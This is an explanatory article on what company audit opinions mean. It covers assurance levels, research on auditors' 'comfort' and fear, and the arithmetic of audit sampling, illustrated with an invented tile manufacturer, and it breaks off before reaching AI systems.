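# Auditor comfort and what an audit opinion can mean, from company accounts to AI systems

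## What an audit opinion is

An audit opinion is a signed statement in which an independent examiner concludes whether someone else's claim meets agreed criteria. The best-known kind concerns company accounts. Each year, a company's managers prepare financial statements (a balance sheet, statements of income and cash flow, and explanatory notes), and an outside accounting firm examines them and attaches a report of a few pages. Shareholders and lenders use that report to decide how far to rely on the figures. Practitioners also give opinions on greenhouse gas statements, lottery systems and supply chains, but company accounts have the most developed rules, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

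Two bodies set the auditing standards that matter most here. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards that many countries adopt, and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States.

### The parties and the parts

An audit involves three parties: the organisation that makes the claim, the auditor, and the people who rely on the opinion. Marlow Tiles, an invented manufacturer, reports a profit before tax of £4 million and a stock of tiles worth £6 million. Its managers prepare the accounts and are responsible for them. Its shareholders and bank want to use the accounts but cannot inspect the warehouses themselves. Under IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the purpose of the audit is to increase these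 users' confidence in the accounts.

PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), which sets out the general duties of American auditors, separates the job of auditing accounts from that of writing them and requires the auditor to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". Under the international standard, an audit can go ahead only if the managers accept responsibility for the accounts, for the internal controls that keep serious errors out of them, and for giving the auditor access to records and staff.

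The work has four parts: a claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. A single line in the accounts contains several claims, which PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on evidence, sorts into five categories of "assertion". For Marlow's £6 million of stock, the assertions are that the tiles exist, that the figure includes all of them, that their value is right, that Marlow owns them, and that the accounts classify and describe them properly. An auditor could be certain that the tiles exist without knowing whether their value is right.

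The criteria come from an accounting framework, such as International Financial Reporting Standards. One requires Marlow to value its stock at the lower of its cost and what it would fetch after selling costs. Without such a rule, an outsider could not check the claim that the stock is "worth £6 million". Evidence is any information the auditor uses to compare the claim with the criteria.

The conclusion covers only that comparison. IFAC states that the opinion does not assure users that the company will survive or that its managers run it well. American auditors must add a paragraph to their report when they have substantial doubt about a company's ability to continue, but even then the opinion on the accounts can be favourable, because a failing company can still report its condition accurately.

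### Material misstatement and sufficient appropriate evidence

A misstatement is a difference, caused by error or fraud, between what the accounts report and what the framework requires. It may be a wrong amount, a wrong classification or a missing note. A misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts, and the auditor has no duty to find misstatements that are not material.

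Auditors use judgement to decide how large an error must be to count as material. The international standard on materiality gives five per cent of profit before tax as an example for a manufacturer, which for Marlow would be £200,000. A miscounted pallet worth £900 falls far below that. But an error of £50,000 could still be material if correcting it would put Marlow in breach of its loan agreement. A favourable opinion usually includes the phrase "in all material respects", and a reader who does not know the threshold cannot tell what size of error the audit was designed to find.

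Before signing a clean opinion, the auditor must have "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which the PCAOB divides into relevance and reliability. The auditor needs more evidence where the risk of misstatement is higher and less where the evidence is better, but collecting more of the same weak evidence does not make up for its poor quality.

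The relevance of audit evidence depends on which assertion the auditor is testing. If Marlow's auditor picks fifty entries from the stock list and finds the tiles on the shelves, that supports the claim that the listed tiles exist, but not the claim that the list is complete. To test completeness, the auditor has to pick tiles from the shelves and look for them on the list.

The PCAOB gives some general rules for judging how reliable evidence is. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company, evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. A letter sent straight to the auditor by Marlow's bank therefore counts for more than Marlow's own cash ledger. Each method of gathering evidence also has weaknesses. Asking staff questions is never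 enough by itself to support a conclusion on an important assertion. Watching staff work provides evidence only about the time they are being watched, and they may work differently because an auditor is there.

Evidence can also count against the managers' claim. Missing information can itself be evidence, for example if Marlow's directors refuse to put a statement in writing.

Standard setters are revising the rules on audit evidence, mainly because so much of it is now electronic. When a company gives American auditors electronic information that it received from outside, such as a downloaded bank statement, they must now find out where it came from and how the company handled it. They must then test either whether the company altered the information or the company's controls over it. PCAOB (2025) confirmed that this requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December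 2025. Internationally, IAASB (2026) has proposed a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for judging its relevance and reliability, with comments due by 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027.

### The four forms of opinion

An auditor who has finished work on Marlow's accounts may have evidence that supports them, evidence of a material misstatement, or too little evidence to tell. In the second and third cases, the auditor also has to decide whether the problem is confined to one area or pervasive, meaning that it undermines the accounts as a whole. These judgments lead to one of four forms of opinion.

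| Form | When the auditor gives it | Example for Marlow Tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (in the US "unqualified"; informally "clean") | Sufficient appropriate evidence supports the accounts | "In our opinion, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects, the financial position of Marlow Tiles." |
| Qualified | A material misstatement, or a material gap in the evidence, is confined to one area | "In our opinion, except for the possible effects of our being unable to count the stock in the northern warehouse, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects, the financial position of Marlow Tiles." |
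| Adverse | The evidence shows misstatements that are material and pervasive | "In our opinion, because Marlow Tiles has left out a subsidiary whose debts exceed the group's reported assets, the financial statements do not present fairly its financial position." |
| Disclaimer | The gap in the evidence could have effects that are material and pervasive | "Because a fire destroyed the accounting records, we could not obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, and we do not express an opinion on the financial statements." |

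Adverse opinions and disclaimers are both bad news for Marlow, and a bank will usually refuse accounts that carry either. An auditor gives an adverse opinion when they have enough evidence to know that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer when they don't have enough to know either way. A company whose records have burned may therefore receive a disclaimer even though its accounts are accurate.

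If the auditor cannot reach the required level of assurance, and a qualified opinion would not tell users enough, IFAC requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion or, where the law permits, to withdraw. PCAOB allows an unqualified opinion only when the auditor has obtained sufficient appropriate evidence that the accounts are fair. An auditor who found nothing wrong, but had little chance of finding problems, does not have that evidence.

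### Reasonable and limited assurance

An audit gives "reasonable assurance", which both boards describe as high but not absolute. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the chance of giving a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an acceptably low level. Neither board gives a percentage for "high" or "acceptably low".

Accountants also sell a cheaper service, called a review, which gives only limited assurance. An audit ends with a positive conclusion that, in the auditor's opinion, the accounts present the company's position fairly, while a review ends with a negative conclusion that nothing has come to the accountant's attention to make them believe otherwise.

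The two sentences require different work. For an audit of Marlow, the auditor assesses where misstatements are likely, inspects contracts and invoices, attends the stock count, writes to customers and the bank, and may test the company's controls. For a review, the practitioner mostly asks questions and looks for figures that do not fit together. For example, the practitioner might ask the finance director how the staff counted the stock, then compare the total with last year's and with sales. If the answers are plausible and the ratios look normal, the practitioner would not ordinarily visit the warehouse, and ten thousand missing tiles might never come to anyone's attention. The negative sentence may still be true. Its value depends on how hard the practitioner looked, which the reader cannot tell from the sentence.

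### Why the evidence persuades without proving

Even the fuller work of an audit does not amount to proof. Most of the evidence behind an opinion is, in IFAC's wording, "persuasive rather than conclusive". The phrase is more than fifteen years old and remains in force. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025), the Australian version of the international text, repeats it word for word.

IFAC gives three reasons why an audit cannot provide certainty. First, the accounts contain estimates. Nobody can know in December exactly how many of Marlow's customers will fail to pay, and more testing will not remove that uncertainty. Second, the auditor's methods are limited. Managers may withhold information and colluding staff may forge documents, but the auditor is not trained to authenticate papers and has no legal power to search an office. Third, time and money are limited, since users want the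 opinion while the figures still matter and at a price somebody will pay. These limits matter most for fraud by senior managers, dealings with related parties, breaches of law, and events that might cause the company to fail, which are among the things users most want to know about.

When the American board, the PCAOB, rewrote its general standard, it removed a passage on the limits of an audit, including a remark that the auditor mostly relies on evidence that is "persuasive rather than convincing". Several commenters, most of them audit firms, had asked the board to keep the passage because they feared that the public would otherwise expect more of an audit than it can deliver. PCAOB (2024) agreed that absolute assurance is unattainable and repeated the remark in its explanatory release, but left the passage out of the standard, reasoning that the meaning of reasonable assurance had not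 changed. In the final text, the board kept a short statement that reasonable assurance is "not absolute assurance" and a warning to auditors against "being satisfied with evidence that is less than persuasive".

These limits excuse the auditor from proving that the accounts are right, but not from gathering enough evidence. Under the international standard, difficulty or expense is not a valid reason to skip a procedure that has no alternative. If a material fraud at Marlow comes to light two years later, that does not by itself show that the audit was done badly. Whether the audit met the standard depends on the procedures, the evidence and the report based on them, so a careless audit can fall short even if its opinion happens to be right.

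### The Association's definition and what it leaves out

A committee of the American Accounting Association, a body of accounting academics, wrote the textbook definition of auditing in the early 1970s. MyEducator's *Audit Defined* reproduces the definition, which describes auditing as "a systematic process of objectively obtaining and evaluating evidence" about assertions concerning economic actions and events. The process aims to establish the "degree of correspondence between those assertions and established criteria" and to communicate the result to interested users. The definition therefore includes a claim, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and the people who rely on the result.

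Sociologists who studied auditing found problems with this definition. *Auditing Stories about Discomfort* (Carrington and Catasus, 2007) contrasts it with a rival description from that research, in which audits are rituals of verification that produce comfort, a feeling in the auditor. The definition covers gathering and weighing evidence but has no rule for when to stop. Two auditors could both check Marlow's stock systematically and objectively, and one could sign after fifty items while the other went on to five hundred.

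The standards also leave the auditor to decide when to stop gathering evidence. IFAC treats whether the evidence is sufficient as a matter of professional judgement. PCAOB's *AU Section 326* (1980), an American standard since superseded, stated that the measure of the validity of audit evidence "lies in the judgment of the auditor", and that audit evidence differs from legal evidence in this respect. In its 2024 release, PCAOB described reasonable assurance in terms of the auditor's state of mind, as a "degree of satisfaction" that the evidence supports the accounts.

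By the end of the work, Marlow's auditor may have looked at three hundred of ninety thousand invoices, watched the stock count in one of four warehouses, and relied on the finance director's explanations for part of the rest. The opinion still covers the accounts as a whole, so what entitles the auditor to sign it?

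## Comfort: how auditors decide they have enough evidence

In practice, auditors sign when they feel comfortable, although the standard setters' test is whether they have sufficient appropriate evidence. For *The Auditor at Work*, Broberg (2013) observed and interviewed auditors at the Big Four, the four largest accounting networks, and found that from their point of view the quality of an audit "is about comfort". Field researchers have studied how that feeling arises since the early 1990s, but whether it is a good guide to the truth of the accounts is a separate question.

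### What comfort is

Comfort is an auditor's feeling that the team has done enough work to sign the opinion. An auditor may become comfortable with a single figure, such as Marlow's stock, weeks before becoming comfortable with the opinion as a whole. The feeling is about the audit work, not the client's prospects, so an auditor who warns in the report that Marlow may collapse can still be comfortable signing it.

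An auditor can be comfortable without being certain. Comfortable auditors usually still have several doubts, but have decided that these are too small or too unlikely to delay the opinion. An auditor who waited for certainty would never sign, because audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

Auditors also do not put a number on their comfort. Derks, de Swart and colleagues, in *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence*, measure the strength of statistical evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose Marlow's auditor starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a figure is free of material misstatement, then gets a test result that is three times as likely if the figure is sound as if it is misstated. Multiplying the two gives odds of 12 to 1, a probability of about 92 per cent. A colleague who disputes the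 4 or the 3 can change it and redo the calculation, but cannot do this if the auditor reports only that she is comfortable. Two auditors who both say they are comfortable might, if asked for a probability, give 80 and 99 per cent.

Complacency is harder to separate from comfort, because the two may feel the same. A complacent auditor has reached that feeling without raising doubts, or by dismissing them instead of dealing with them. Someone who met the auditor only on the day of signing might not be able to tell whether the auditor was comfortable or complacent.

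### Comfort as the product of a team

The idea comes from Brian Pentland, an American organisational researcher who did fieldwork with audit teams for *Getting Comfortable with the Numbers* (1993). Pentland wanted to know how small acts in a client's back office, such as ticking an invoice against a ledger, add up to something that strangers across an economy rely on. Pentland took the term from the auditors, who spoke of getting comfortable, and turned to the American sociologist Randall Collins for an explanation.

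Collins starts from the idea that people can reason through complex situations only to a limited extent, so they fall back on routine, tacit assumptions and a sense of which group they belong to. They renew that sense in face-to-face encounters that Collins calls interaction rituals. Such a ritual needs people in the same place, a barrier to outsiders, a shared object of attention and a shared mood. As the participants notice one another's attention and mood, both grow stronger. They come away with a feeling of solidarity, more confidence and energy, and words or objects that stand for the group. They carry these into their next encounter, so the rituals form chains. In *Interaction Ritual Chains*, Collins also applies this very general theory to sex, social class and private thought.

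An audit team meets these conditions for weeks at a time. A few people sit in a borrowed meeting room, apart from the client's staff, and work on the same figures towards the same deadline. Amyar, Hidayah and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the backstage of audit engagements*, note that audit teams are small and short-lived, so their members have to come together quickly. On Pentland's analysis, a procedure such as testing fifty invoices gives the team both information about the invoices and a shared experience of having dealt with them. The team becomes comfortable with figures that began as claims by managers, who have reasons to make themselves look good. The tests can therefore be part of a ritual and still be informative.

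Comfort also depends on what auditors call gut feel. *How auditors identify and report key audit matters* (Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg, 2023) cites Pentland for the description of gut feel as an "emotional resource" that practitioners draw on alongside formal methods. A senior auditor might review Marlow's monthly sales, find every line properly documented and still feel that December's sales are too good. She has found no error and could not defend the feeling in writing, but she sends a junior back to the December invoices because of it. She moves on when the feeling subsides.

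Auditors pass comfort to others by signing off on work. The junior who tested the invoices initials the working paper that records the test. The senior reviews and initials the paper, the manager reviews the senior's file, and the partner, who has probably seen none of the invoices, signs the opinion. In Pentland's account, each sign-off allows the next person to be comfortable because someone else is. The partner's signature then passes that comfort to shareholders and lenders, who have seen neither the invoices nor the file.

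Doubts can be lost as work passes up the review chain. For *An Ethnographic Study of Front-line Audit Work in China*, Zou (2020) spent ten months among auditors in Dalian and Beijing, learning the work of a junior. Teams there marginalised people who asked "too many questions", challenged the leader in public or strayed from the working-paper template. A junior in such a team may well initial a paper without mentioning her doubts. Amyar and colleagues studied teams in Indonesia's government audit body that had too few resources and poor plans. Both team members and leaders played down their own responsibility and cut procedures back, and the leaders supervised superficially. A leader's initials on a paper don't show how carefully the leader read it. Both studies cover particular settings, but nothing in the review chain itself prevents the same problems elsewhere.

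Researchers can't easily study any of this from the audit files. The file on Marlow's sales would contain the fifty invoices and the initials, but probably not the senior's unease about the December figures. Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg interviewed 42 senior staff about how they choose "key audit matters", the most significant issues of the year's audit, which they must describe in their reports. They interpreted the answers using a distinction from Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, between the frontstage of an audit, where standards and working papers give an appearance of structure, and a messy backstage, where tasks vary and outcomes are ambiguous.

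Pentland's explanation has one large gap. Interaction ritual theory fits a surgical team or a film crew about as well as it fits auditors. It explains how a feeling spreads through a group and grows stronger, but not why auditors become comfortable with one figure in the accounts and stay uneasy about another.

### Relief from particular discomforts

Carrington and Catasus studied that gap by asking auditors what made them uncomfortable. They interviewed twenty seniors, the people who run an audit day to day, and looked for the "allies" and "foes" in each story. These could be people or things, such as a helpful finance director (an ally) or a tight time budget (a foe).

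They interpreted the answers using a theory of comfort from nursing, where researchers had asked what it means to make a patient comfortable. In this theory, comfort has three senses. Comfort as a state means having few enough discomforts to be at ease, and Carrington and Catasus call its opposite "uncomfort". Comfort as relief is the easing of one discomfort, as when a missing delivery note turns up. Comfort as renewal is a change in what it takes to be comfortable. If Marlow's auditor learns in February that a buyer will use these accounts to price the whole company, the stock count that satisfied her in January may no longer be enough, even though the evidence has not changed.

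These distinctions give a partial rule for when to stop gathering evidence. An auditor reaches the state of comfort when she decides that she has relieved enough of her discomforts, not necessarily all of them, and what counts as enough depends on who gets involved in the audit. The amount of evidence needed for comfort therefore isn't fixed, even for one auditor and one set of accounts.

The interviews are biased, since people who are asked about discomfort will tell stories of discomfort, and twenty seniors cannot speak for the partners who sign. But the idea of relief is useful because it separates easing a worry from how the worry is eased. Some ways are poor. An auditor who signs for a test she skipped may feel relieved, but she has learned nothing about the accounts. Carrington and Catasus cite a survey from the late 1970s in which half of 1,526 members of the American accountants'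 institute admitted signing off audit steps they had not carried out, without noting the omission. The main reason they gave was pressure to meet time budgets. Later surveys repeated the finding many times, although they too are now old.

### Fear for most of the audit

Guénin-Paracini, Malsch and Paillé (2014) observed and interviewed 44 professionals in the French branch of a large audit firm for *Fear and risk in the audit process*. They concluded that auditors feel comfort only at the end of an audit, and until then mainly feel fear. *Fear and Auditing*, an account of the study from Smith School of Business, where Malsch taught, describes auditors frowning, turning pale or red, biting their nails, holding their breath, checking things twice and taking pills for stomach ache.

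The auditors feared getting it wrong above all. One senior auditor compared the job unfavourably with a detective's, because a detective at least knows that somebody has committed a crime. The comparison also helps explain why the fear lasts. A detective can stop after finding the culprit, but an auditor who has found nothing may be looking at honest accounts or may have missed an error, and another day of finding nothing would not fully settle which.

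According to Guénin-Paracini and colleagues, audit firms cultivate this fear by formal and informal means to keep auditors vigilant, push them beyond their usual effort, counter the numbing effect of habit and protect the firm's reputation. But firms also need auditors to overcome the fear eventually, because otherwise they could not form a conclusion and deliver it with conviction.

The researchers describe two ways auditors cope with the problem. One is "practical intelligence", a partly bodily skill that experienced auditors use when strictly following standard procedures is not enough. Many interviewees thought relying blindly on the official methods was the surest way to fail, because the methods were unwieldy and kept them from getting a feel for the client. The other is defensive. Auditors may distance themselves from the problem, hurry through a high-risk area, apply the firm's methodology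 mechanically or lower their idea of a job well done. In extreme cases, they stop wanting to do good work and find other reasons to go to the office.

Both routes lead to comfort, which undermines the distinction between comfort and complacency. An auditor who has filled in every form without thinking has still felt real fear and then relief. She has worried, as a comfortable auditor should, but she got rid of the worry without finding out whether it was justified.

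These observations call for some caution, because the observers worked in one firm in one country and used a psychodynamic theory, which disposes a researcher to look for anxiety in ordinary behaviour. A person may also bite her nails over a deadline or a difficult boss. The interviews did support reading the behaviour as concern, but a more recent study suggests that "fear" covers at least two things. Aarhus University's *A little worry makes auditors sharper* reports that Pajunen and colleagues (2025) distinguish a normal, useful worry from a persistent dread of failure, lawsuits and reputational damage. Only the dread lowers job satisfaction, which may then lead people to leave. Pajunen and colleagues asked about keeping staff and not about errors found, so their results are better evidence of which fears auditors can bear than of which ones improve an audit.

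### Unease about a client that has broken no rule

Auditors can also be uneasy about conduct that the accounting rules permit. One example is real earnings management, in which managers try to reach a profit target by changing how the business operates. They might postpone repairs or offer steep discounts in the last week of December. In accruals-based earnings management, managers bias the accounting estimates instead.

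Marlow could raise its reported profit by making more tiles than it sells that year. If its factory has fixed costs of £3 million a year and it makes and sells one million boxes, each box is assigned £3.00 of fixed cost and Marlow deducts the whole £3 million from the year's profit. If it makes 1.2 million boxes but still sells one million, each is assigned £2.50. Marlow then deducts £2.5 million for the boxes sold and records the other £500,000 on the balance sheet as part of the unsold stock. Reported profit is £500,000 higher, which is two and a half times the materiality threshold, but the accounts contain no misstatement provided Marlow can sell the extra boxes for more than they cost.

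In *Real Earnings Management*, Commerford, Hermanson and colleagues (2016) interviewed 20 experienced auditors about clients whose managers change operations to hit short-term targets. The auditors often spotted this through routine work, by comparing figures, talking to managers or knowing the business. Most found it troubling, and they described their unease in terms of emotion and the bodily senses as well as risk. They were troubled mainly because such managers set a poor tone and might also be distorting estimates, which could lead the auditor to sign off on a real misstatement.

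Some auditors discussed the matter with the client, some became more sceptical, and some changed their risk assessments and procedures. A few may even resign. In an earlier conference version, Commerford and colleagues reported that auditors considered accruals-based earnings management the more significant audit issue but found real earnings management harder to detect. Some of those interviewed thought clients had moved from accruals-based to real earnings management after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that tightened corporate reporting.

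There is reasoning behind this discomfort. The auditor notices something lawful about the tiles, infers something about the people who run Marlow, and so looks harder at an unrelated figure, such as the allowance for unpaid invoices. Interviews alone could not establish whether auditors actually behave this way or only believe they do. *The Effect of Real Earnings Management on Auditor Scrutiny*, by Commerford, Hatfield and Houston, tested this with an experiment that varied whether a client had managed its earnings through real transactions. Auditors were stricter about the managers' subjective estimates when it had.

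The inference can still be wrong. *Auditor Sensitivity to Real Earnings Management* (2018) points out that such conduct is hard to tell apart from normal business decisions. Marlow may have built up stock because it expects a large order in March. In that case its auditor's unease is understandable, but the extra work will uncover nothing.

### Checklists, doubts and more evidence

Altiero, Baudot and Hazgui interviewed 45 auditors, from firms of varying sizes, about how they decide they have enough evidence. Krasteva posted the researchers' summary of the results in *Are we good? or do we need to keep going?* (2025).

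The auditors usually began with their firms' lists of documents to collect, criteria for judging them, and set thresholds for sampling and testing. This was often sufficient for straightforward items. It tended to fail for items that involved an estimate, an unusual transaction or a high risk, because an auditor could have all the documents and still be unsure what to conclude from them. The auditors then had to interpret the evidence rather than work through a list.

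Auditors who felt uneasy might gather more evidence, revise a threshold or rethink what was happening at the client. They also drew on past experience, the client's history and colleagues to adjust how much evidence they needed. Conversations with specialists, reviewers and the client often determined whether they stopped or carried on. Any comfort was provisional, because a new document or a reviewer's question could bring the unease back and start the process again.

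An auditor can become comfortable by gathering evidence, which changes what she knows about the accounts, or by recalibrating, which changes how much she thinks she needs to know. Her relief doesn't show which of these has happened. Recalibrating may be sound, for instance when a specialist points out that an error of the kind she feared could never exceed a few thousand pounds. It may also be what the French researchers saw when auditors relaxed their idea of a job well done.

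Altiero, Baudot and Hazgui had to rely on what auditors remembered and chose to tell them. An auditor who is asked how she decides she has enough evidence has good reason to remember the times she kept looking for more. Their study is therefore better evidence of the range of things auditors do when uneasy than of how often they do each one.

### One doubtful debt

An invented case at Marlow shows the steps in order. At the year end, customers owe the company £5 million, and the finance director has set aside £150,000 for invoices that will never be paid. Nadia, the senior on the audit, is uneasy about a housebuilder that owes £600,000 and has started paying two months late. The director has made no specific allowance for this debt. If the builder paid nothing, the loss would be three times the £200,000 materiality threshold.

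| What Nadia does | Why her unease falls | What it adds as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the finance director about the builder | He is calm and says it has always paid in the end | Little: a spoken answer from the person who made the estimate, though she can test it |
| Compares the allowance with last year's | It is three per cent of the debts in both years | Almost nothing about this builder |
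| Compares last year's allowance with last year's losses | Marlow allowed £140,000 and lost £155,000 | Some: the director's method works for ordinary customers |
| Traces payments since the year end to a statement sent to her by the bank | The builder paid £350,000 in January and February | Strong: £250,000 remains at risk |
| Talks to her manager | He has often seen builders pay late in winter | Little: general experience, with no new fact about this one |
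| Completes the firm's checklist for estimates | Every box has a tick | None |
| After a question from the partner, inspects a repayment agreement and finds the first instalment on the March bank statement | The builder has paid another £100,000 | Strong: £150,000 remains at risk |

Nadia is comfortable after the checklist, even though £250,000 is still outstanding, and would have stopped there if the partner's question hadn't made her uneasy again. She is still not certain of the debt when she signs it off. The builder could fail, and a loss of £150,000, though below the threshold, could be material when combined with other errors.

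Most of the evidence came from three of the seven steps: the review of last year's losses and the two bank statements. The bank statements are stronger evidence than the director's assurances because they come from outside Marlow and are in writing, which ACCA's *Audit evidence when is enough enough* (2024) also lists as a mark of reliability. The review of last year's losses could not have settled the matter alone, but evidence is cumulative, as the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *1051 Sufficient appropriate audit evidence* notes, and the review gave Nadia grounds for accepting the rest of the allowance.

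Suppose Nadia had done nothing except ask the director, compare the percentages, talk to her manager and fill in the checklist. Each of those steps reassured her in the original sequence, and together they could easily have reassured her enough to sign, even though the amount at risk would still have been £600,000.

Nadia might also have ordered a credit report on the builder. A comfortable auditor would not, because a good report would change very little, while a bad one would reopen the whole question. Rowe (2019), in *Auditors’ comfort with uncertain estimates*, examined this problem in an experiment with experienced auditors. Rowe argues that more support for an estimate makes auditors more comfortable only while they still need it to be confident. After that, further support is a possible challenge to what they already believe and can make them less comfortable. The paper's subtitle,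 "More evidence is not always better", applies to Nadia's peace of mind but not to the quality of her conclusion.

### Whether comfort or fear drives the work

The field researchers disagree about which feeling keeps an auditor working. In Pentland's account, auditors build comfort together as they work, helped by the team's routines. The French study found that fear keeps auditors working and that comfort arises only at the end, when the fear stops. Altiero, Baudot and Hazgui describe something between the two, in which comfort comes and goes throughout the audit, though this is hard to reconcile with the French finding.

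Some of this difference is vocabulary. Commerford and colleagues treat discomfort as the fear of failing to identify misstatements, so for them, moving from fear to comfort is the same as relieving discomfort. Some of it depends on what the auditor is comfortable about. Nadia can be comfortable with the housebuilder's debt in March and still frightened about the opinion until April. The research method also matters, because researchers who sit with a team for weeks see the long hours between decisions, while interviewers who ask auditors how they decide mostly hear about the moments of decision.

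The two accounts still disagree about whether an auditor who has stopped worrying will do thorough work. If teams reach comfort mainly through shared routine, a calm team with good habits should be thorough. Broberg's finding that auditors reach comfort through structured judgements fits that view. If auditors work hard because they are afraid, the same calm team may stop too early, and firms are right to keep their staff a little afraid. But the French study also found that too much fear leads to mechanical or hurried work, so more fear does not always produce more evidence. The researchers, quoted by Smith School of Business, call confidence without fear a "risky cocktail" and say that fear without confidence is dangerous too.

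None of these studies can show whether calm or frightened teams find more errors, because none compared them on the same accounts. The interviews and observations support the narrower conclusion that unease often prompts an auditor to look again, and that she often stops when it goes away. But it can go away because she has seen evidence, such as a bank statement, or just because she has ticked a box.

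## Sampling: what a tested part shows about the whole

An auditor can calculate how much a random sample shows, which she cannot do for a finance director's calm manner or a manager's long experience. If Nadia tests 60 of Marlow's 90,000 sales invoices and finds nothing wrong, simple arithmetic gives the highest error rate she could reasonably have missed. But the arithmetic holds only under certain conditions, and auditors usually combine it with estimates of risk that nobody has measured.

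### What sixty clean invoices show

Suppose a share p of Marlow's invoices is wrong. An invoice that Nadia picks at random is right with probability 1 − p, and if she picks n invoices, all of them are right with probability (1 − p)^n. Each pick slightly changes the share of wrong invoices among the rest, but with 90,000 invoices the effect is negligible.

If 10 per cent of the invoices were wrong, all the invoices in a sample of sixty would be correct about once in 550 samples. If 1 per cent were wrong, they would all be correct 55 per cent of the time. Sixty correct invoices are therefore strong evidence against an error rate of 10 per cent but weak evidence against one of 1 per cent.

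To state a single limit, Nadia chooses a confidence level, here 95 per cent, and finds the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If all sixty sampled items are clean, Nadia can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no more than about 4.9 per cent, which for Marlow would be nearly 4,400 wrong invoices. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, she needs 299 clean items, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05.

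Dividing three by n approximates the bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. This gives 5 per cent for 60 items and 1 per cent for 300, so an auditor who wants to halve the bound has to double the sample.

The size of the population hardly affects what a sample can show. Three hundred invoices are only a third of one per cent of Marlow's total, but if they are chosen at random and contain no errors, they put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the error rate. The bound would be almost the same for a company with nine million invoices.

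The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the error rate were 4.9 per cent or higher, a sample of sixty would show no errors at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the error rate is below 4.9 per cent, because that probability also depends on how likely a high error rate was before the test.

A single wrong invoice among the sixty would raise the bound to about 7.7 per cent. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on sampling, allows Nadia to treat the error as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only after extra work has made her highly certain that it does not represent the rest. Otherwise she has to project it onto the whole population. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard, gives the example of an auditor who tests every twentieth item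 and finds overstatements of $3,000. That auditor's estimate for the whole population is twenty times that, or $60,000.

An auditor who insists on a sample with no errors can also reject accounts that are good enough. If 1 per cent of Marlow's invoices were wrong, an error rate Nadia would accept, she would still have a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one error in a sample of sixty. Both standards treat a false alarm as the lesser problem, because the extra work that follows usually corrects it. After a falsely reassuring sample, Nadia has no reason to do extra work.

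### From invoices to pounds

An error rate for invoices does not show how much money the errors add up to. If 900 of Marlow's invoices are wrong, the total error might be a few hundred pounds or several million. Auditors address this with monetary unit sampling, which samples individual pounds instead of invoices.

Marlow's customers owe it £5 million. Nadia lists the debts one after another, picks a random starting point within the first £50,000, and then takes every 50,000th pound. She examines the whole debt that each of these 100 pounds belongs to. Any debt of £50,000 or more is certain to be selected, including the housebuilder's £600,000, while a debt of £500 has a one in a hundred chance. If all the debts she examines are correct, she divides three by 100 to get an upper bound on the overstatement of about 3 per cent of £5 million, or £150,000, which is below the £200,000 materiality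 threshold.

The method is much worse at detecting understatement. A debt's chance of selection depends on its recorded amount, so a debt recorded at £100 that should be £10,000 has only a one in 500 chance of being selected. A debt that Marlow left off the list cannot be selected.

### The audit risk formula

Auditors seldom rely on a sample alone. They combine it with what they already believe about the client, using the audit risk formula:

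audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would be materially misstated if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor decides how much audit risk to accept, estimates inherent and control risk, and works out from these how much detection risk to allow.

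Suppose Nadia will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent and an error rate of up to 1 per cent. If she puts inherent risk at 1 and control risk at 0.5, detection risk can be as high as 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5), or 0.10. She therefore needs a sample large enough that, if 1 per cent of invoices contained errors, she would have at most a 10 per cent chance of finding none. Solving 0.99^n ≤ 0.10 gives a sample of 230 invoices, all of which must be clean. Other risk estimates would give very different sample sizes.

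| Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Clean invoices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 299 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 230 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 161 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 69 |

If Nadia lowers her two estimates from 1 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.2, she cuts her testing by 70 per cent before looking at any invoices. If the 69 invoices she still tests are all clean, they would, on their own, bound the error rate at only about 4.2 per cent. Invoices with a 1 per cent error rate would pass this test half the time. The rest of her assurance comes from her estimates. If the right values were 1 and 0.5 after all, the audit risk would be 25 per cent, five times what she meant to accept.

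Nadia may have good grounds for the lower figures, such as few errors in earlier audits and her own tests of the controls. The PCAOB accepts smaller samples where inherent and control risk are lower. But nobody has counted how often the controls of companies like Marlow fail, so her 0.2 is a judgement. An auditor who has grown comfortable with a client can lower both figures, which makes the sample given by the formula smaller. IAASA also lets auditors set the sample size by professional judgement, without a formula.

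### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the auditor selects items at random from a complete list and recognises any error in them, and that the population does not react to being sampled.

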